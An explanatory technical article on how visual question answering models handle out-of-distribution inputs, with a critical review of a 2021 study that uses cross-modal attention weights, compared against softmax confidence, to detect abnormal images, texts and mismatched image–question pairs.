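# How vision-language models handle unexpected inputs, and whether cross-modal attention helps

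## What the models are and what counts as an unexpected input

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Given a street photograph and the question "What color is the hydrant?", a VQA model should reply with something like "black and yellow". *Regularizing Attention Networks for Anomaly Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Lee, Cheon and Han, 2020) mentions that blind people can use VQA by taking a picture with a phone and asking about it. Such a user will sometimes send a blurred picture, a sentence that is not a question, or a question about an object outside the frame. Many VQA models choose from a fixed list of answers, and they return one of those answers even for inputs like these.

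Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers have asked whether a model's architecture affects how it handles unexpected inputs. Much of that work concerns cross-modal attention, the learned weights that relate parts of the image to the question or its words.

### From a photograph and a question to an answer

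*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that won the 2017 VQA Challenge in enough detail to follow one question through it. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) sets out the same design, which later papers call BUTD. The model was trained mainly on VQA v2, which has about 650,000 answered questions on about 120,000 images.

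The photograph goes through an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it has learned to find. For each box, the detector passes on 2,048 numbers that summarise how that part of the picture looks, but not the label, such as "hydrant". Teney and colleagues keep either the 36 strongest boxes or a number that varies with the image, up to 100. When the number is fixed at 36, even a picture of a single handwritten digit yields 36 boxes, so the later stages receive an input of the same shape whatever the picture shows.

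The model splits the question into words, drops any after the fourteenth, looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each remaining word, and runs a recurrent network over the sequence. The network's final state, a vector $q$ of 512 numbers, represents the whole question. The vector of the $i$-th region is written $v_i$.

Attention then decides how much each region contributes. The model computes a raw score for every region from $v_i$ and $q$ together, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the regions with those weights:

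$$a_i = w^{\top} f([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $f$ is a small learned network and $w$ is a learned vector. The middle formula is the softmax function. If three regions showing the hydrant, the kerb and the sky had raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the average $\hat{v}$ would mostly describe the hydrant.

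Fusion combines the image and question features into one representation. BUTD passes $q$ and $\hat{v}$ through separate learned layers and multiplies the results element by element. A classifier then gives a raw score to each of 3,129 candidate answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. The candidates are the answers that occur more than eight times in the training set, and they include no correct answer for about 7% of the training questions.

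Many VQA classifiers turn these raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, as the attention step does. Teney and colleagues found that a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, worked better because several answers to one question can be right. Lee and colleagues still apply a softmax to the raw scores when they measure the confidence of such models. This doesn't change the top answer, but it can change the confidence. If one answer has a raw score of −10 and the other 3,128 have −20, the sigmoid gives the best answer 0.00005, which amounts to rejecting every answer, while the softmax gives it 0.88.

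### How the designs differ

BUTD compresses the question into one vector before any attention takes place, so it computes a single weight per region:

`question → one vector → one weight per region → averaged image vector → fusion → answer`

A question such as "Is the umbrella next to the man red?" mentions several things, and one vector has to represent them all. Kim, Jun and Zhang (2018), in *Bilinear Attention Networks*, therefore compute a weight for every pair of word and region. A fourteen-word question and 36 regions give 504 weights:

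`every word × every region → table of weights → joint vector → answer`

The BAN model can be compared fairly cleanly with versions that use simpler attention, because all of them have nearly the same number of parameters, about 32 million. Attention from a single question vector to image regions scored 64.59 on VQA questions. Co-attention, which weights the words and the regions separately, scored 64.79, and BAN's word-to-region attention scored 65.36. These differences are small, though larger than the variation over three random starts, and none of the test questions was abnormal.

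Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering*, borrow their attention from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Each item sends out a query vector $q$, and the items it may draw on have key vectors, stacked in a matrix $K$, and value vectors, stacked in $V$. The output is a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

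where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In their model, MCAN, words attend to words, regions attend to regions, and regions also attend to words. Several such layers follow one another, each with several parallel sets of weights, or heads. A region in MCAN spreads a total weight of one over the words of the question, whereas BUTD spreads a total of one over the regions. The largest weight therefore means something different in the two models, which matters to anyone who reads a score off it.

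Later models start from a transformer that has already learned from millions of captioned images. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a comparison of five such models, sorts them into two families. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) describes a single-stream model as one transformer that receives the words and the regions as one sequence. A dual-stream model has a separate stack for each modality, followed by cross-modal layers in which each side draws on the keys and values of the other:

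`single-stream: [words + regions] → one transformer → answer`

`dual-stream: words → stack; regions → stack; both → cross-modal layers → answer`

A single-stream model can relate any word to any image region from its first layer on, while a dual-stream model can do so only in certain layers. These models were pretrained on between 3 and 10 million image–text pairs before they were trained on VQA. Comparing one of them with BUTD therefore changes the training data as well as the attention. The change in training data is a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could produce the result.

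CLIP has no cross-modal attention. It is a dual encoder, meaning that one network turns the image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and the two meet only in a similarity score:

`image → vector; text → vector; the two vectors → cosine similarity`

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports training on 400 million image–text pairs. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and fills an $N \times N$ table with the similarity of every image to every text. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of the rest. CLIP therefore learns to score how well a text fits an image, and it needs an additional mechanism to answer questions.

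Most current systems are generative. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a simple one, LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder produces features, a learned matrix projects them to the size of word vectors, and a language model reads the resulting visual tokens together with the text. *LRCP* (2026) and *BtsPruner* (2026), two papers on reducing the computation such models need, both describe this combination of encoder, projector and language model as the design of most large vision-language models today.

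`image → encoder → projector → visual tokens; [visual tokens + question] → language model → answer, token by token`

Attention between image and question now happens inside the language model's ordinary layers, with no separate module for it. Other generative designs, such as Flamingo, do add dedicated cross-attention layers. The fixed answer list has gone as well. The model assigns the answer $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ the probability

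$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $F^v$ and $F^t$ are the visual and text tokens. It can write that the picture shows no airliner, if its training has made that reply likely. Its confidence is harder to pin down than a classifier's, because a long answer multiplies many probabilities: three tokens at 0.9 each already come to 0.73.

### Kinds of abnormal input

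Lee and colleagues sort anomalies in VQA by where the abnormality lies:

| Image | Question | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | ordinary | the image is unlike the training images | a handwritten digit with a question about objects |
| ordinary | OOD | the sentence is not a question | a street photograph with a line from a film review |
| OOD | OOD | both of these | a handwritten digit with a line from a film review |
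| ordinary | ordinary | the two do not belong together | "What color is the airliner?" with no airliner in view |
| ordinary | ordinary | the right answer is missing from the list | a road sign that reads "reduce speed" |

A mismatched pair, as in the fourth row, is hard to detect by checking the image and the question separately, because each is normal on its own. The image is common under $p(v)$ and the question is common under $p(q)$, but the pair is rare under the joint distribution $p(v, q)$. Lee and colleagues also include in this category questions that need no image, such as who is president of the United States.

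The road sign is a different kind of problem. The photograph and the question are ordinary, and a person would answer at once. The difficulty comes from the 3,129-answer list, and a model with a longer list might not have this problem.

Shi and Lee, in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*, use three categories: visual novelty, linguistic novelty and novel combinations. These overlap with the categories in the table, but their linguistic novelty is wider because it includes well-formed questions in an unfamiliar style, such as questions that focus on spatial relations more than those in VQA v2 do. Lee and colleagues define an OOD question as text that is not a question. Two studies can therefore both report results on "OOD questions" when one used film reviews and the other used grammatical questions about the picture, although the film reviews should be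 far easier to detect.

"Anomaly detection" also includes finding defects in photographed products, as in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024). This is a different task because no question accompanies the image.

### Detecting an anomaly and answering in spite of it

Anomaly detection means recognising that an input is abnormal, while robustness means still answering correctly when inputs shift. Shi and Lee measured the robustness of X-VLM, a large transformer, after training on VQA v2. It correctly answered 78.4% of questions on VQA v2, 55.8% on GQA, which pairs photographs with machine-written questions, and 32.9% on CLEVR, which shows computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. Models trained on GQA and CLEVR reach 73.6% and 99.8% on those datasets, respectively, so harder questions do not explain the fall.

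A perfect detector would not change the model's 32.9% accuracy on CLEVR. It would let the model decline every CLEVR question, including the third or so that it gets right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Losing the correct answers may well be worth it for a blind user reading a medicine label, but probably not for a photo-tagging service. The handwritten digits raise the same issue. "What number is this?" has a correct answer, but Lee and colleagues still want the model to flag the image because they consider its answers to such pictures unreliable.

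*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats predicting errors as a separate task from OOD detection, because a model can fail on an ordinary input and succeed on a strange one. The field uses these terms loosely. Lee and colleagues, for example, write of "robustness" to anomalies where their experiments measure detection, so the word in an abstract doesn't reliably show what a study tested.

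### Why a model can be confident about something it has never met

The usual detector needs no extra training. It takes the probability of the model's top answer, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags the input if that probability falls below a threshold. With $f_i(v, q)$ for the raw score of answer $i$ among $N$ candidates,

$$\text{MSP}(v, q) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(v,q)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(v,q)}}$$

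In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for image, text and speech classifiers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline was still not trivial to beat.

MSP can go wrong because the formula makes the probabilities sum to one over the listed answers, and "none of these" is not among them. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between raw scores, which the exponential magnifies. Three answers with scores 5, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. These probabilities are the same whether the 5 came from a clear photograph or from an accident of the weights. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

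Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this high confidence is unavoidable for a common class of networks. A network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero) is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. For almost any input $x$, multiplying by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually moves $\alpha x$ into a region that it never leaves. There, each raw score changes linearly with $\alpha$, the gaps between scores widen without limit, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1.

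The theorem has limited bearing on VQA. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues point out that their result does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover BUTD, whose layers are not piecewise linear. The theorem explains why high confidence far from the data is unsurprising, but not how often it occurs on pictures that a user might send.

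In VQA, MSP can also be high on an unexpected input because the question alone often suggests an answer. MSP estimates how certain the answer is given the image and the question, $p(a \mid v, q)$, and does not directly measure how common the image and question are, $p(v, q)$. When Lee and colleagues gave BUTD images of handwritten digits and asked about the numbers in them, it answered with high confidence that there were none.

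MSP can still help detect anomalies that receive high confidence, provided normal inputs usually receive higher confidence. In the noise experiment, the classifier was even more confident about real digits than about noise, so a suitable threshold could separate most of the noise from the digits.

### Reading an AUROC

The standard summary of that comparison is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows the trade-off between correct and false decisions as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen anomalous one, so one can compute it by counting the pairs in which it does.

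Suppose a model has MSPs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three normal inputs and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on three anomalous ones. There are nine pairs of one normal and one anomalous input. The normal input at 0.9 beats all three anomalies. The one at 0.7 beats two of them and loses to 0.8, and so does the one at 0.4. That makes seven wins in nine pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{3 + 2 + 2}{9} \approx 0.78$$

A tie counts as half a win. A score unrelated to abnormality would win half its pairs and get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Some papers multiply the result by 100, so 0.78 is written as 78.

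An AUROC below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. If the groups in the example changed places, the score would rank only two of the nine pairs correctly, and the AUROC would be 0.22. Shi and Lee obtained an extreme value of 0.016 on CLEVR with RIAD, a method that hides parts of an image, has a network fill them in, and treats a large error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. CLEVR's few plain objects on a grey background are easier to fill in than the cluttered photographs the network had learned from, so the CLEVR images nearly always scored as more normal than the normal ones.

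Reversing the score would raise the result from 0.016 to 0.984, but on a set of cartoon scenes it would lower the same method's result from 0.584 to 0.416. Someone who does not know in advance what anomalies will arrive therefore cannot know whether to reverse the score.

The AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal inputs raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second measure, based on precision, partly for this reason. They also found that the choice of anomalies can change the result a great deal. They used the MSP of a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text to detect other kinds of text. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but 0.61 for blog posts, which read more like newspapers.

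### Two readings of the question about attention

Asking whether cross-modal attention helps with unexpected inputs can mean asking whether a model built with it copes better than one built without it. Testing this requires comparing architectures with training data and model size as equal as possible, and measuring either their accuracy on shifted inputs or how well the same detection score works in each. Comparing BUTD with a single-stream transformer would not isolate the effect of attention because, as noted above, the transformer has also seen millions of extra images.

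The question can also be whether attention weights are useful for detecting unexpected inputs. This can be tested with a single trained model by computing several scores from it, such as its MSP and its largest attention weight, and comparing their AUROCs on the same inputs. Lee and colleagues took this approach when they proposed flagging an input if the largest attention weight is small. All four of their models have cross-modal attention.

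Cross-modal attention could help detect unexpected inputs without helping the model answer them correctly, or the reverse. On a picture of a digit, BUTD's weights might spread evenly over the 36 regions, which would reveal the anomaly, but the answer could still be wrong. Word-to-region attention might also help a model answer correctly on unfamiliar photographs, even if its weights were too similar for normal and abnormal pairs to be separated by a threshold.

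## The 2021 study that used attention strength to detect anomalies

Lee and colleagues proposed at the 2021 AAAI conference to flag an input when its largest attention weight is small. They also concluded more broadly that cross-modal attention modules are "the key to detecting various anomalies" in models with several kinds of input. Their experiments support the proposal in part but don't test the broader conclusion.

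### The models and the test data

Lee and colleagues trained BUTD, BAN, MCAN and MHB+ATT on VQA v2. MHB+ATT, which comes from *Beyond Bilinear* (2017), weights the words of the question, combines them into one vector, and uses that vector to weight the image regions. Its attention is therefore similar to BUTD's, but its fusion step is more elaborate. All four models received 36 regions per image and at most 14 words of text.

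The normal inputs came from VQA v2, and the abnormal ones from these sources:

| What is abnormal | Test data |
|---|---|
| Image | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects and animals) |
| Question | 20 Newsgroups (posts to discussion groups), Reuters 52 (news stories), IMDB (film reviews) |
| Image and question | every combination of the image and text sets above |
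| Pairing of the two | VNQ (questions about general knowledge or philosophy), QRPE (questions about an object that the picture does not show) |
| Answer missing from the list | 4,303 VQA questions whose correct answers are too rare to be on the list |

### From attention weights to a score

Lee and colleagues object to MSP because it measures confidence in an answer, not whether the input is normal. When they showed BUTD a handwritten digit and asked how many animals were in the picture, its output was "1" with 93.1% confidence. When they asked for the colour of the flower, its output was "brown" with 65.8% confidence.

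They also argue that fusion can hide an abnormality. To illustrate this, they plotted BUTD's fused vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. Vectors from abnormal images with ordinary questions were mixed in with the normal vectors, but vectors from film reviews were separate. The plot therefore supports the argument only for images, and only weakly, because a two-dimensional plot can lose differences that exist in the full vectors.

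The score that Lee and colleagues propose instead is the maximum attention probability (MAP). It comes from the attention weights, which the model computes before fusion. Let $a(v_i, q_j)$ be the raw attention score for region $i$ and word $j$, with $K$ regions and $M$ words:

$$\text{MAP}(v, q; T) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{a(v_i, q_j)/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{a(v_k, q_m)/T}}$$

BUTD and MHB+ATT use one vector for the whole question, so $M = 1$. For models with several attention heads, MAP is the average of the heads' maxima. MCAN also has several layers. Lee and colleagues use only the first because they believe it selects the relevant information, which the later layers refine.

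Suppose BUTD receives three regions and the question "What color is the hydrant?". If the region with the hydrant has a raw score of 4 and the other two have 1, then at $T = 1$ the largest weight is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^1} = \frac{54.6}{60.0} \approx 0.91$$

If there is no hydrant and all three regions score 1, each weight is 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first picture and flag the second.

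The temperature $T$ divides the raw scores before the softmax. Setting it to 3 lowers the 0.91 to 0.58 and leaves the 0.33 unchanged. At a low temperature, MAP mostly reflects how far the highest raw score is above the second highest, while at a high temperature it reflects how far the highest is above the average. Changing $T$ can therefore change which of two inputs has the higher MAP, which can change the AUROC. Lee and colleagues chose $T$ to maximise the AUROC on a tenth of the training samples.

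Lee and colleagues assume that a large weight indicates a normal input. They expect the model to attend strongly to some region when the image and the question are normal and belong together, and not to attend strongly to any region otherwise. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Three raw scores of 4 also give a maximum weight of 0.33, so three regions that all fit the question well get the same maximum as three that all fit it badly.

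This problem could arise with counting questions. Suppose someone asks how many sheep are in a field, and 20 of the 36 regions show sheep. If each sheep region has a raw score of 4 and every other region has a score of 1, the largest weight is 0.05. It would be 0.36 if only one region showed a sheep, even though the question is equally reasonable in both cases.

### Training the attention to spread out on anomalies

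Outlier exposure is an existing way to improve detection with MSP. It continues a model's training on known anomalies until the answer probabilities on them become nearly equal. Lee and colleagues designed a counterpart for attention weights. Their further training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\log p(a \mid v, q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalous}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\big(1 - A_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

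where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight for region $i$ and word $j$. The first term rewards correct answers on normal inputs. The second rewards even attention on anomalies, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The weights from the hydrant example show how the second term works. For 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, the sum of logarithms is about −2.49. For three weights of 0.33 it is −1.22, which is higher. More generally, shifting a little weight from a larger value $x$ to a smaller value $y$ changes the sum at the rate

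$$\frac{1}{1 - x} - \frac{1}{1 - y}$$

This is positive whenever $x > y$, so any uneven distribution can be improved, and the maximum occurs when every weight equals $1/(KM)$. The paper's appendix proves the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. Lee and colleagues call their method maximum-entropy regularisation. The second term reaches its maximum at the same point as the entropy of the weights, although it is a different function.

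The study took its anomalies from the training portions of TinyImageNet, VNQ and QRPE. It started from fully trained models and trained them for 15 more epochs, using a $\lambda$ of 0.00001. With the extra term included from the beginning of training, BUTD reached only 44% accuracy.

Both kinds of further training made the models less accurate on ordinary VQA v2 questions:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After outlier exposure | After attention regularisation |
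|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 62.6 | 54.9 | 61.9 |
| MHB+ATT | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| BAN | 63.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| MCAN | 64.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

BUTD lost about 0.6 points with attention regularisation and 7.7 with outlier exposure. Part of that difference arose because Lee and colleagues updated every parameter in the model when they applied outlier exposure. When they updated only the layers after fusion, BUTD lost 3.7 points and detection stayed the same. MCAN lost nearly the same amount with both methods, 1.9 and 2.3 points.

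### Results on abnormal images and sentences

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC, multiplied by 100, over the five image sets and the three text sets. Scores marked "(T)" and those in the last two columns use an adjusted temperature.

| | MSP | MSP (T) | MAP (T) | MSP after outlier exposure | MAP after regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal images** | | | | | |
| BUTD | 60.3–61.4 | 71.5–75.6 | 89.0–92.7 | 75.0–75.5 | 97.8–99.7 |
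| MHB+ATT | 53.8–54.2 | 41.6–42.4 | 89.7–91.5 | 95.9–97.1 | 94.7–99.2 |
| BAN | 54.8–55.0 | 34.8–35.3 | 99.0–100 | 54.1–59.7 | 100 |
| MCAN | 58.7–58.9 | 58.1–58.3 | 83.4–84.5 | 64.0–64.2 | 95.1–95.3 |
| **Text that is not a question** | | | | | |
| BUTD | 59.9–70.2 | 69.2–81.5 | 76.4–78.2 | 45.4–47.5 | 92.8–97.0 |
| MHB+ATT | 49.4–54.1 | 50.2–55.0 | 77.4–78.9 | 70.0–77.7 | 91.1–94.3 |
| BAN | 56.1–64.3 | 76.3–83.2 | 78.1–81.7 | 60.0–62.6 | 82.5–87.3 |
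| MCAN | 57.3–62.3 | 56.3–62.6 | 81.1–85.4 | 67.6–75.3 | 88.7–94.2 |

On abnormal images, MAP did much better than MSP in all four models, even without further training. Its advantage on text was less consistent. With an adjusted temperature, MSP detected news stories better than MAP in BUTD (81.5 against 76.4) and slightly better in BAN. Seven of the twelve MAP results on text are below 80, although the article's prose describes every MAP result as above 80.

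Adjusting the temperature sometimes made MSP much worse. BAN's AUROC on digits fell from 54.8 to 35.0, which means that BAN was usually more confident about digits than about normal inputs. On news stories, BAN's AUROC rose from 64.3 to 83.2. The chosen temperature evidently suited the text better than the images, so the MSP (T) column doesn't show MSP's best possible result on each.

MSP may also be a weak baseline for these models. Lee and colleagues trained them with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for sigmoid outputs. A model trained this way can reject every answer by lowering all its raw scores, but the softmax discards their overall level. Lee and colleagues defend MSP on the grounds that the models use it to choose their answers. However, a sigmoid would lead to the same choices, because it also preserves the order of the raw scores. They do not report results for the largest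 sigmoid output, which would have been an obvious alternative.

Outlier exposure helped little in most cases, and it pushed BUTD below chance on text. The exception was MHB+ATT, whose MSP reached 95.9 to 97.1 on abnormal images after outlier exposure and beat regularised MAP on four of the five image sets, so fusion does not always hide an abnormal image. Lee and colleagues suggest that MHB+ATT's visual features, which have five times as many dimensions as those of the other models, preserve the abnormality through fusion, but they did not test this by varying the feature size.

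When both the image and the text were abnormal, MAP reached an AUROC of 99.7 to 100 for BUTD and BAN and 96.6 to 97.7 for MHB+ATT, all without regularisation. The paper gives no such results for MCAN. MSP also did well for BUTD, scoring 91.5 to 95.8 after temperature adjustment.

### Results on mismatched pairs

QRPE tests the idea behind MAP most directly, because only the combination of photograph and question is abnormal. A score that measures whether a photograph and a question belong together should do well on it.

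Without regularisation, BUTD's MAP had an AUROC of 49.6 on QRPE, no better than chance. MHB+ATT reached 56.6 and BAN 61.7. All three did better on VNQ, where BUTD reached 60.9, MHB+ATT 75.8 and BAN 73.5. But VNQ is an easier test, because a question about philosophy can stand out by its wording alone.

Lee and colleagues explain the failure with examples in their appendix. BUTD tends to put a large attention weight on a prominent object even when the question is about something else. If someone asks about an airliner and the picture shows a large bus, BUTD may put most of the weight on the bus. This contradicts their assumption that attention will be weak when the image and the question do not match.

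Le, Le and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for this behavior in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*. Attention is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so they argue that it may act as statistical pooling, averaging image features in a way that happens to help with answers, instead of selecting the information relevant to the question. If so, a large weight would not show that the model had found what the question was about.

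Regularisation improved the results on QRPE only when the training anomalies included mismatched pairs. Lee and colleagues trained several versions of BUTD on different anomalies and compared the AUROCs of their MAP scores:

| Anomalies used in training | CIFAR-10 images | Reuters text | QRPE pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.5 | 76.4 | 49.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.9 | 79.0 | 47.1 |
| IMDB | 57.6 | 99.8 | 46.9 |
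| TinyImageNet, IMDB | 99.8 | 99.9 | 44.3 |
| TinyImageNet, QRPE | 97.8 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| TinyImageNet, VNQ, QRPE | 98.0 | 97.0 | 84.8 |

Training on abnormal images and film reviews together gave nearly perfect results on both kinds of anomaly but lowered the QRPE result to 44.3. A model can therefore learn to spread its attention for strange images and strange text without learning whether an ordinary question fits an ordinary image.

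Training on one kind of anomaly can also harm the detection of another. Lee and colleagues write that regularising on one modality does not improve detection in the other, but in the table, BUTD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images dropped from 90.5 to 57.6 after training on film reviews alone.

They also compared regularised MAP with two earlier detectors designed for irrelevant questions. This comparison uses accuracy after setting a threshold, so the figures do not correspond to the AUROCs above:

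| Accuracy (%) | VNQ | QRPE |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector for each dataset | 92.3 | 76.7 |
| Regularised MAP, BUTD | 93.8 | 78.0 |
| Regularised MAP, MHB+ATT | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| Regularised MAP, BAN | 82.0 | 59.7 |
| Regularised MAP, MCAN | 72.1 | 56.6 |

BUTD and MHB+ATT, which compress the question into one vector, beat the earlier detectors. BAN and MCAN, which relate individual words to individual image regions, did much worse. One might expect the reverse, since word-to-region attention should make it easier to notice that nothing in the picture matches "airliner". Lee and colleagues suggest that an attention head in BAN or MCAN might attend strongly to question words such as "what", which are present whether or not the question fits the picture, but they report no measurements of the heads to support this.

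The choice of regulariser explains part of BAN's poor result. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues replaced the sum of logarithms with a penalty on the variance of the weights, which also favours even attention. This raised BAN's AUROC on QRPE from 63.6 to 79.5, still below BUTD's 89.0 and MHB+ATT's 94.4. BAN's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.4 points with the variance penalty, compared with 0.1 with the logarithms.

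The article says that MSP cannot detect irrelevant questions, but its main tables contain no MSP results for them. The only ones are in the appendix, for a modified BUTD that takes each candidate answer as a further input and scores how well the answer, image and question fit together:

| AUROC, modified BUTD | VNQ | QRPE |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| MSP (T) | 92.0 | 70.8 |
| MAP (T) | 69.9 | 45.4 |
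| MSP after outlier exposure | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| MAP after regularisation | 96.0 | 89.1 |

Without further training, MSP performed much better than MAP on both datasets. These results come from one unusual model and may not hold for the other four, but they contradict the claim about MSP. They also suggest that regularised MAP does better on mismatched pairs because it was trained on such pairs.

### Results on answers missing from the list

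The order of the two scores was also reversed for questions whose correct answer was not among the candidates:

| AUROC | MSP | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 87.2 | 51.5 |
| MHB+ATT | 90.7 | 51.3 |
| BAN | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| MCAN | 81.3 | 71.5 |

This is what Lee and colleagues expected. Of the 4,303 questions, 1,676 require reading text or numbers in the picture. A model can find the right part of the image and still have no suitable answer to choose. When asked what a sign reading "Jordan" said, BUTD answered "street" with only 14.4% confidence. MSP sometimes fails here too. For a red sign that read "detour", BUTD answered "stop" with 98.2% confidence.

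MCAN's MAP of 71.5 does not fit this account, and Lee and colleagues do not discuss it. If MAP depended only on whether the image and the question are normal, it should have stayed near 50. MCAN's attention weights may depend partly on the type of question, since questions about text and numbers have typical wordings. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Other reasons for a small maximum

A softmax weight depends on how many items share the total and on how similar they are. MAP could therefore be low for reasons unrelated to whether the image and the question fit together. Both effects are inferences from the formulas, and Lee and colleagues consider neither.

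**Duplicate regions.** The 36 regions of an MNIST digit all come from a picture only 28 pixels wide. Anderson and colleagues remove overlapping boxes separately for each object class, so boxes that cover the same strokes can remain if the detector assigns them to different classes. Suppose all 36 regions had the same feature vector $v$. BUTD would then compute the same raw score $w^{\top} f([v, q])$ for each, and every weight would be

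$$\frac{1}{36} \approx 0.028$$

whatever the question. Small differences between the regions would change little. If the raw scores differed by at most 0.5, the largest weight could not exceed 0.045. MAP would then detect that the picture looks much the same everywhere. It would also flag a photograph of a clear sky with the question "What color is the sky?", which is a perfectly normal input.

Some of the results are consistent with this. BUTD's AUROC changed little across the image sets, although they range from digits to photographs of animals. All the sets have very low resolution, which could make the regions similar.

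In the MCAN attention layers of Yu and colleagues, each region spreads its weight over words, so duplicate regions do not reduce one another's weights. If Lee and colleagues used these weights as the layer computes them, the effect should be much weaker in MCAN, and MCAN did have the lowest MAP results on abnormal images. The effect would not disappear, because the largest weight among 36 different regions tends to be higher than the largest among 36 identical ones. MCAN differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

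BUTD's AUROC on small images rose from about 90 to nearly 100 when the images came with abnormal text instead of ordinary questions. If duplicate regions always kept its weights close to 1/36, changing the text would make no difference. The regions must therefore differ enough for the text to affect their weights, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation.

**Text length.** As *Knowing Where to Look* (2018) notes in an analysis of attention in VQA, BAN's weights sum to one over all pairs of word and region. A film review fills all 14 word positions, whereas "What color is the airliner?" has five words. If the weights were even, each would be

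$$\frac{1}{14 \times 36} = \frac{1}{504} \approx 0.002 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{5 \times 36} = \frac{1}{180} \approx 0.006$$

Length also matters when one pair stands out. If the best pair has a raw score of 5 and the others have 0, the largest weight is 0.45 for the five-word question and 0.23 for the fourteen-word text. MAP could therefore separate reviews from questions partly by their length.

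Whether this happens in BAN depends on how it handles short questions. Kim and colleagues fill the unused word positions with zeros, and they describe excluding empty positions from the softmax only for the image. If the empty word positions are included in the softmax, every question has 504 weights and the lower limit is always 1/504. The effect is more certain in MCAN because Yu and colleagues exclude empty positions for both the image and the text. A region's maximum weight is then at least 1/14 (0.07) for a long text and 1/5 (0.20) for a five-word question.

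Length can account for only part of the results on text. Extra words do not add weights in BUTD and MHB+ATT, yet their MAP still reached 76.4 to 78.9 on text that was not a question. BAN and MCAN reached 78.1 to 85.4, so any contribution from length may be a few points at most.

No experiment in the article or its appendix controls for either effect. The appendix covers training settings, pairs with two abnormal inputs, the variance penalty, the modified BUTD and a set of examples. Lee and colleagues could have cut the film reviews to the length of ordinary questions, or measured how similar the 36 regions within each image were to one another and compared normal and abnormal images that scored the same.

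### Whether detection depends on cross-modal attention

Lee and colleagues tested only models with cross-modal attention, so their experiments can show that MAP is sometimes a better score than MSP, but not that a model without such attention would be worse at detecting anomalies.

Many of their anomalies would also be easy to detect without attention. The images in the five abnormal sets are between 28 and 64 pixels wide, so a rule that flags very small images would separate nearly all of them from VQA photographs. Checking whether the text ends with a question mark would catch most of the news stories and film reviews. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets are far from VQA and describe them as easy anomalies. A high AUROC on them is weak evidence that the method would detect a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar kind of scene. Shi and Lee later tested MAP on more realistic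 shifts.

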